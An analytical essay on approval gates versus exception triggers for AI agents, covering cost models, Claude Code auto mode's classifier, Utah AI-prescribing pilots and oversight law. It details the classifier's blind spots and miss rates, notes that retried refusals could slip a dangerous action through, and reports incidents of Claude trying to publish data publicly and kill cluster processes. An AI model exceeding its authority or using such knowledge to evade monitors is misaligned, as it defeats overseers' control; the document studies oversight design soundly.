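A gate delays every listed payment, including the rent, while a trigger delays only those that look unusual. But the gate's workload is easier to forecast. If 60 payments exceeded €10,000 last month, about as many probably will next month. A trigger's workload depends on what arrives. If the largest supplier redesigns its invoices, the trigger may stop all of them in the same week, much as the San Francisco blackout caused many robotaxis to request help at once.

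Gates are also more predictable for everyone else. Suppliers can learn that large payments take a day longer, and the agent can request approval before it starts a task instead of halfway through. But a fraudster can also learn the limit and bill just under it, at €9,900. A detector's score for a forgery is harder to predict, although a patient fraudster can keep trying.

After a bad payment, the company will want to know who was responsible. A gate records who approved the payment, or who wrote the list of payments needing approval and left it out. If the payment passed a trigger, the record may contain only an unfamiliarity score of 0.31 and a threshold of 0.40, because nobody considered the invoice. Whoever chose the threshold was balancing misses against false alarms across thousands of invoices and can't easily answer for one of them.

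### When deciding in advance pays

Lawmakers face a similar choice between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because they settle its content before anyone drives. A duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what was reasonable. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone has to work out the right answer in advance, but less work to apply, because nobody has to work it out again in each case. Rules are therefore better when cases are frequent and alike, and standards when cases are rare and varied.

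In a simplified form, let *F* be the cost of working out a rule, *r* the cost of applying it to one case, *s* the cost of deciding one case on its merits, and *n* the number of cases. The rule is cheaper when

$$F + nr < ns \iff n > \frac{F}{s - r}$$

Suppose the company's managers would spend €1,800 worth of time deciding which large payments may run without approval. Each review costs €10 and software could apply the rule for almost nothing, so the rule would pay for itself after replacing 180 reviews. If it exempts rent, wages and energy bills, and these make up 55 of the 60 large payments each month, that would take a little over three months. A rule for patent translations would cost about as much to work out, but the company might use it only once, saving €10.

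The analysis applies better to the choice between settling an answer in advance and asking a person for one than to the choice between gates and triggers. "Allow" and "never" are complete rules. A gate settles only that a person will decide, and the reviewer then works rather like a court applying a standard. A gate therefore takes much less work to write than a rule. Deleting all supplier records is too rare to deserve a rule on frequency alone, but the company can gate it without working out when such a deletion would be right. Adding the action to the list takes a minute, which the size of the possible harm easily justifies.

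The timing also differs, because courts usually judge what people have already done. Drivers don't wait for a ruling before they set off. An approval gate holds a payment until someone reviews it, and that delay makes deciding case by case more burdensome for an agent than Kaplow's comparison would suggest. Auditing payments after they have gone out is closer to how a court works.

Kaplow also separates when someone decides from how detailed the decision is. A rule can be detailed and a standard can be simple, although people often complain that rules are crude. The €10,000 limit holds the rent and misses forty payments of €900 because it depends only on the size of each payment, not because someone set it in advance. The limit on a supplier's 30-day total is also a rule, and it fits the danger better. A company with a crude gate should therefore try refining it before concluding that it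 needs a detector.

A person's decision on a case flagged by a trigger can also become a rule for later cases, as a court's ruling on an unclear standard can in law. For example, if the clerk has checked the patent translator after a trigger flagged the first invoice, and expects monthly invoices, the company can add a permission for that supplier, account and amount to the list. The later invoices are then covered by the list.

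### Whether the harm prevented is worth the delay

The fourth premise of the argument for gates is that the harm prevented is worth the delay. Let *π* be the share of held requests that are dangerous, *h* the share of those that the reviewer refuses, *L* the loss from a dangerous request that goes through, *c* the cost of a review and *d* the average cost of the delay. The gate is worthwhile when

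$$\pi h L > c + d$$

Suppose one held payment in a thousand is dangerous, each dangerous payment would lose the company €40,000, and review and delay together cost €10 per held payment. The reviewer must catch at least a quarter of the dangerous payments for the gate to cover its cost. A reviewer who catches 70% prevents an average loss of €28 per held payment. At the 13.6% catch rate that Anthropic measured among its testers, the average falls to €5.44, which is less than the €10 cost.

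Besides taking up a reviewer's time, an approval can cost the company money if it comes late. If a reviewer approves a €12,400 payment too late to get a supplier's 2% discount for prompt payment, the company loses €248. The average cost of delay doesn't show such losses, so it makes sense to order the reviewer's queue by deadline.

According to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service AI agent, while the model's computation makes up 20 to 25%. When a bank uses an agent to take on new customers, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. The cost percentages leave out fixed costs such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. McKinsey bases these figures on its own analysis and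 doesn't publish the calculation.

If the figures are about right, halving the price of computation would cut variable costs by about 11%, and halving the amount of review by about 36%. McKinsey therefore advises companies to redesign the work so that fewer exceptions arise and reviews are simpler. This is better than just reviewing less, because a bank that halves its reviews may let through twice as many errors, and the resulting losses would appear elsewhere in its accounts.

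In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that banks should collect evidence on where review catches serious problems and where it only adds delay. He adds that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene. A low refusal rate alone can't show whether review works, but planted test requests could.

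### Ways to join them

The simplest combination calls a person when either condition holds. If 1,000 invoices arrive in a month, the gate holds 60, the trigger stops 50, and three of these meet both conditions, the reviewer gets 107 requests. Requiring both conditions would cut that to three, but the changed account number and the patent translation would then go through without review.

A more careful design waives some gates for familiar requests, as the standing permission for the rent does. But it should never waive the gate on bank details, because the fraudster has deliberately made everything else look familiar.

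An exception trigger can also tighten the approval gates. If a supplier sends two strange invoices in a week, the software could hold every payment above €500 to that supplier until a clerk has phoned them. This limits the damage from ordinary-looking invoices that arrive alongside the strange ones. Banks may not be ready to adjust controls this way. Pan asked a senior leader at a global bank whether an agent's permissions could change in real time as conditions changed. The Business Times reports that the leader called the question difficult and said it needed further analysis.

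### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode combines a list of safe actions, an automated reviewer and a condition for calling a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described the design in March 2026. When the agent proposes an action, the software takes these steps:

1. It allows the action if the action is on a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, or if it fits a narrow permission from the user.
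2. It allows changes to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them through version control, which keeps earlier versions.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, a separate language model that first gives a quick yes or no and has instructions to block in case of doubt.
4. If the quick answer is to block, the classifier looks again and reasons at length before it decides.
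5. If it still blocks the action, the software returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way.
6. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and calls the user. If the agent is running where no user can answer, the software ends the run.

Auto mode sets aside overly broad permissions, such as permission to run any Python command, because they would let the most damaging commands bypass the classifier. The classifier must also judge what a command does, not just its name. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier examines the program. This addresses the weakness of lists that match a command's text, but only to the extent that the model can predict what the command will do.

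The classifier compares the action with more than twenty kinds of forbidden act, including mass deletion of stored data and switching off logs. It then checks whether the user authorised this particular action. A question such as "Can we fix this?" doesn't authorise any changes. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so the agent can't argue for approval and instructions hidden in a web page don't reach the classifier. However, without this information, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels job "abc123", for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

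Anthropic tried a version that received only the actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

The classifier works like an approval gate with a machine as the reviewer, and the count of its refusals is the exception trigger. Neither measures how unfamiliar a situation is. The count needs no knowledge of the training data, and harmless work rarely sets it off. If the classifier refuses 0.4% of harmless actions, independently of one another, three refusals in a row will almost never happen. Twenty refusals in a session would take about 5,000 harmless actions, which could happen in a very long session.

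Two incidents inside Anthropic show what the classifier can stop. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier refused, and the software asked the user what to do. In the other, which Anthropic also reported in August, Claude tried to end processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs on hundreds of processors. A list could have caught the first by requiring approval for anything that leaves the company. The second is harder to cover with a list, because agents routinely stop their own processes.

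### How often it is wrong

Anthropic has published several error rates, each from a different set of actions:

| Test | Actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by the agent for Anthropic's employees, March 2026 | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, March 2026 | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to send data out, March 2026 | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
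| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers, August 2026 | 1,053 | Missed 11% |

The second look keeps the rate of false alarms low but also causes some of the misses. The quick answer alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 dangerous ones. A company that cared more about misses than interruptions could act on the quick answer alone, but it would get about 21 times as many false alarms.

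The 17% and 11% rates differ partly because the cases differ. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. The commands in the August study were clearly dangerous and replaced something unrelated, so there was less to mistake for consent. Anthropic had also improved the classifier by then. Chance may explain the rest, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

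With these rates, the earlier example of 10,000 requests, ten of them dangerous, comes out as follows:

| Reviewer | Dangerous requests stopped, of 10 | Harmless requests refused, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at the testers' catch rate | 1.4 | About 300 |
| Auto mode, at the March miss rate | 8.3 | About 40 |
| Auto mode, at the August miss rate | 8.9 | About 40, if the March false alarm rate still holds |

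The rows combine numbers from different tests. The 300 refusals come from ordinary users, the 1.4 from paid testers, and the 40 from Anthropic's own staff. The 10,000 actions in the March test may include file reads that would never have produced a permission prompt, in which case the false alarm rate per prompt would be higher. But these differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 1.4 and 8.3.

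A person and a classifier together may do little better than the classifier alone. In the August study, stopping every command that either one refused would have caught 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused six that the classifier allowed. If their errors had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. The commands that fooled the classifier were apparently harder for people too, so a company shouldn't multiply the two miss rates to estimate what a combined system will miss.

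Returning refusals to the agent also carries a risk, because an agent looking for a safer way may instead find another version of the same dangerous action. With a 17% chance of a miss each time, an agent that made three such attempts would get at least one through 43% of the time before the software called anyone. This estimate is pessimistic because it assumes that the agent ignores its instructions not to work around a refusal and that the classifier evaluates each attempt independently. If nobody can undo an action, the software should call a person at the first refusal.

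Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic re-graded, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm the user hadn't requested, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval. But users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have given the agent different work. Anthropic also reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll company, included a refusal, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. The classifier may be useful, but at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one refusal.

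Anthropic arranged for two outside organisations to test auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real programming sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on a set of attacks that Apollo had kept hidden from Anthropic, so Anthropic hadn't simply fitted it to known examples. Trajectory Labs tested whether hidden instructions could hijack the agent, and none of 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against the same models without auto mode, so this test is more informative about the models than about the classifier.

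Anthropic still advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. This is consistent with its finding that people review badly, because an engineer who gets one request a week, about a database they are responsible for, has better reasons to read it than the testers had. The tests didn't measure whether such an engineer would catch more than the classifier.

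### Gates that loosen with experience

A company can also start with a gate on every action and relax it as evidence builds up. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial of this approach in medicine. An app from the New York company Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face, scores the acne, and prescribes one of eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) gives the stages:

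1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out.
2. For the next 400, the app sends the prescription itself, and a physician reviews it afterwards, once a week.
3. After that, a physician checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The state has to approve each step, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), so the gate doesn't open automatically at the hundredth patient. The app's prescriptions must agree with the reviewing physicians' decisions in at least 95% of cases, and the app must not miss any "hard stop", a patient who shouldn't get the drug and whose case must go straight to a physician. At every stage, some cases go to a physician before any prescription. The design therefore keeps several limits fixed while the review loosens. The eight medicines are a list of safe actions,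 and Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah* reports that pregnancy and a weakened immune system are among the conditions that exclude a patient.

A hundred cases are enough to find a common fault. If the app really agreed with physicians only 90% of the time, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 agreements in 100. They reveal much less about a rare harm. Suppose a harm occurs with probability *p* per patient and none of the first *n* patients suffers it. The highest rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

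$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 clean cases, the harm could still affect about 3% of patients. After 500, it could affect 0.6%. Nolla would need about 30,000 clean cases to show that it affects fewer than one patient in 10,000.

The sample for judging the hard stops is even smaller, because only patients who should trigger one count. If five of the first 100 patients are in that group and the app catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. Testing the app on invented patients who each have a reason for exclusion would settle this sooner than waiting for real ones. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If enough of those cases involved patients who should be excluded,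 they may be better evidence on the hard stops than the first stage of the trial.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of safety. A physician who sees the app's choice first may accept it out of habit, which would raise the agreement rate without making the prescriptions better. Utah has one protection against this, a physician chosen by the state's medical licensing board to oversee the reviews. Having a second physician choose a treatment without seeing the app's choice would be a stricter test.

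An earlier Utah pilot uses an AI system from Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system passed 28% of cases to a clinician. Reviewers judged 69% of these referrals appropriate and 31% overcautious, so about 9% of all cases reached a clinician needlessly. They agreed with 91% of the renewals the system proposed, which would fall short of the 95% Nolla needs. But that target may be demanding for anyone, since Boyd, who directs the state's AI office, reported in slides on the results that clinicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other.

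About three months after Doctronic's system started, a clinician still had to authorise every renewal, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no solid evidence of benefits either, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later stages. The office also describes a stricter schedule than Nolla's. Clinicians review 250 requests beforehand and must agree with more than 98% of them, then review 1,000 afterwards and must agree with more than 99%. Even if all 250 cases are clean, a harm could still affect 1.2% of patients.

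Once Nolla reaches the last stage, the monthly sample will serve as an audit. A single bad prescription has a 10% chance of being in the sample. If the app makes the same mistake ten times in a month, the chance that a physician sees at least one is about 65%. Physicians can therefore find a recurring fault, though up to a month late. This may be acceptable for acne creams, because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, patients have weekly check-ins, and Nolla must report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. HealthDay points out that no person writes the prescriptions, but each will still carry the name of a clinician, who by the last stage may never have seen it.

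The invoice agent could go through similar stages, separately for each supplier and kind of payment, because handling five hundred electricity bills correctly doesn't show that it can handle an invoice for a crane. The company would also have to decide what resets the count. McKinsey notes that companies often need to adjust their agents every couple of days as models and requirements change, so much of a long clean record may come from earlier versions of the agent. A fraudster who knows that a supplier earns an exemption after twenty honest invoices can also send that many to get one. The company should keep the gate on changed bank details and the limit on a supplier's running total however good the record is.

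## What laws and official guidance require

Few legal texts require an approval gate, and hardly any require an exception trigger. Most require an organisation to make human oversight possible but let it choose the method. The main texts are the EU's AI Act and General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a US Defense Department directive on weapons, and two Singaporean frameworks for agents. IMDA wrote one of the frameworks. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, worked with banks and technology companies to develop the other, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR).

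| Text | Status | Central wording | Nearest method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14(4) | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" | Monitoring by a person |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Binding from 2 December 2027 | "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" | Approval gate |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Binding since 25 May 2018 | No decision "based solely on automated processing" | A ban with exceptions, and a right to human review |
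| IMDA's framework | Voluntary, since January 2026 | "significant checkpoints" and escalation of "anomalous behaviour" | Both |
| SAFR | A proposal, since July 2026 | A checkpoint between each decision and its execution | Mainly gates |
| Directive 3000.09 | In force since 2012, revised in 2023 | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Left open, with one trigger |

### The EU AI Act

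Article 14 applies to systems that the act classes as high-risk, such as those for hiring, credit assessment and medical devices. An agent that pays suppliers probably isn't one of them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, requires providers to equip the people who oversee a high-risk system to monitor it, detect and deal with anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, overrule it, and stop the system in a safe state.

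This requirement relies on a person to notice the anomaly, so it is not an exception trigger. A provider might comply by giving a trained overseer a good display and a stop button, even if the system never alerted anyone. The act comes closest to a trigger in Recital 73, part of the preamble, which explains the articles but isn't binding by itself. Under the recital, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, high-risk systems should, where appropriate, include mechanisms that help the overseer decide "if, when and how to intervene". A warning about an unfamiliar input would be one such mechanism.

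The rule for remote biometric identification is much more specific. If a face-recognition system matches a person on a station camera to a name in a database, the organisation using the system may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This is an approval gate, and the reason given in the recital is the serious consequences of a wrong match.

A second check helps only if the two reviewers don't make the same mistakes. If two independent checkers each reject 60% of false matches, together they reject 84%. But if each also wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, together they reject almost 10% of those. The recital does little to secure independence. It allows one of the two to be the person operating the system. It also accepts an automatic log entry as a sufficient record of the checks, though a log can show only that two people confirmed a match,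 not that the second one looked at the faces.

The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of these systems, so the exception could remove much of the protection.

Neither duty binds anyone yet. The duties for the act's list of high-risk uses, which includes biometrics, were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that came into force six days earlier, postponed them, according to The National Law Review. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Until then, there can be no enforcement record of what regulators will accept as effective oversight.

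### The GDPR and the credit score

Article 22 of the GDPR bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as the refusal of a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The affected person starts this review, usually after the decision, whereas a gate or a trigger brings in a human reviewer beforehand.

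In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a decision can still be "solely" automated if a person merely signs it off, and they required a reviewer with the authority and competence to change it. The EU's Court of Justice went further on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated the score and that the lender had made the decision.

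The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could be left without legal protection, because the lender would not know how the agency had reached the score and the agency would not count as having made a decision. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person objects.

The score can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a clerk at the bank signs the decision. That depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, and the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time. This pattern alone doesn't prove reliance, since the clerk might have refused the same people anyway. A bank could test for reliance by having clerks assess some applications with the score hidden. If they refuse 60 of 100 low-scoring applicants without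 the score and 98 with it, the score changed at least 38 decisions.

### Singapore asks for both

In Singapore's agent framework, IMDA recommends both human approval for irreversible and high-stakes actions and automated monitoring that escalates unexpected behaviour, such as repeated failed attempts to use a tool. It also advises blocking any new type of action for which the organisation has no approval policy, which protects against gaps in the list of actions that need approval. The digital ministry's launch summary, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, mentions only checkpoints that require human approval.

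One of its case studies combines an approval gate with an exception trigger. CodeBuddy, a programming agent from the Chinese company Tencent, normally lets a user approve a type of command once for a whole project. If a later command resembles the approved one but looks suspicious, for instance because it fetches the same web page and then writes an unexpected file, the software requires approval again. None of this is compulsory, but the legal publisher Conventus Law points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

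SAFR starts from the premise that agents act too fast for people to step in, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*. It therefore has software check every action before execution. The software looks at the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and its risk thresholds, and then does one of four things, as Fintech News Singapore describes:

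- It executes the action.
- It rejects the action.
- It sends the action to a person.
- It lets the action proceed but flags it for monitoring.

These checks mostly compare an action with limits set in advance, so they work as gates. A bank could add a rule that sends unfamiliar cases to a person, but the core framework doesn't require one. The fourth outcome is only an alert, so it doesn't stop the payment. A bank can build the checks into the agent or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's calls to other systems. The gateway is closer to the earlier advice to keep the rule outside the model.

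SAFR creates no obligations either. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) says it is neither regulatory guidance nor a sign of what such guidance will contain. MAS did set expectations for all AI in finance on 7 October 2026. They require controls that include human oversight and take effect in two phases, from October 2027 and October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need more specific guidance. An earlier draft of the guidelines told institutions to allow for automation bias and decision fatigue when designing oversight, according to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*.

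### Human judgment over the use of force

The US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each strike.

The directive contains an exception trigger with a fallback state. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive also requires senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, but this gate applies to the weapon, not its use. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

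In the 2026 war on Iran, Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute that strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to *Newsweek*. Public evidence doesn't show how many people reviewed each target, for how long or with what information, so outsiders can't judge whether human review failed or what part AI played. The directive may not cover a system that only proposes targets, because its rules are for weapons.

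### The dispute over mandated approval

The case for a fixed approval rule is that an inspector can check it and that it makes someone responsible. If the law requires approval for every payment above €10,000, an inspector can compare the bank's records with the approvals, and any payment above that amount without an approval is a violation. A duty to involve a person when a payment is unusual is harder to enforce, because the bank can argue that the payment looked ordinary.

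In November 2026, Ravi Menon, a former head of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), asked why an AI agent should have looser boundaries than "a seasoned portfolio manager" (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). The comparison supports limiting what an agent may do more than it supports requiring approval for each action, because a bank usually lets an experienced manager trade freely below a set limit.

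*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal and policy scholar Ben Green, makes the best-known case against requiring human oversight. Green compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice and concluded that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. He also argues that the policies do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to the person who signs off. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

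Green would keep the person involved but require an agency to show first that the algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, with evidence from experiments. The agency would then submit its case to public review. If it can't show both, Green argues, it shouldn't use the algorithm for that decision.

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy made a narrower argument, that requiring approval for every action would slow people down without necessarily making agents safer. It said rules should focus instead on whether people can monitor an agent and step in effectively. Anthropic has a clear interest in this conclusion because it sells agents, which become more useful to customers as they stop less often. But the independent studies of reviewers also give reasons to doubt that approving every action makes agents safer.

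Anthropic's argument doesn't undermine the existing mandates, because none of the texts above requires a person to approve every action. The EU's biometric rule covers a single class of decision, where a mistake could lead to the arrest of the wrong person. Anthropic's own advice to review high-stakes infrastructure changes also amounts to an approval gate for only a few kinds of action.

Green's argument is more damaging, because a reviewer can fail even with a short list to review. Supporters of mandates can reply that a gate has some value even with a poor reviewer, since it blocks the action until someone answers and so leaves time to cancel. That is true of a bank transfer, but it doesn't justify telling the public that someone has checked the decision. Supporters can also reply that exception triggers have the same weakness. A clerk who approves a strange invoice without reading it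 provides no more protection than one who approves a large payment without reading it, so Green's demand for evidence applies to both methods.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for mandating human approval than it seems. A signature identifies who approved a request, but that person may have had thirty seconds to decide and no access to the underlying records. It would be fairer to hold responsible the managers who decided how many requests each reviewer gets and what the screen shows. A law can do this and still require human approval if it makes the organisation prove that its reviewers catch bad requests.

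### What a regulator could measure

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests of compliance with Article 14, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a gate exists, that reviewers have been trained and that the stop button works, but it can't show whether anyone notices a dangerous request.

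IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, and looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. These figures are easy to collect, but rejection rates are weak evidence of whether review works, and reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before clicking without checking more carefully. Comparing reviewers with their colleagues also fails to detect carelessness if they are all equally careless.

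Planted requests are a better test for a gate. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that an organisation catches more than 80% of dangerous requests. With *n* planted requests, the pass mark is the smallest *k* that satisfies

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\, 0.8^{\,i}\, 0.2^{\,n-i} \le 0.05$$

For 50 planted requests, the reviewers must catch at least 45. An organisation that catches 90% on average would pass only about 62% of the time, so good organisations would often fail. With 200 requests, or about four a week for a year, the pass mark is 170 and the same organisation would pass about 99% of the time. The inspector should also try to get a listed action past the gate by another route, such as setting up a standing order instead of making a payment, because planted requests don't test whether the list covers such alternatives.

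To test an exception trigger, the regulator could submit unfamiliar cases and record how many the system refers to a person, how long the person takes to answer, and what the system does in the meantime. The regulator would also need to count false alarms, since a trigger that stopped every case would catch all the unfamiliar ones. The test cases would have to stay secret and change from year to year so that a company could not tune its detector to recognise them. Even then, the test would cover only the kinds of unfamiliar cases that the inspector had thought of.
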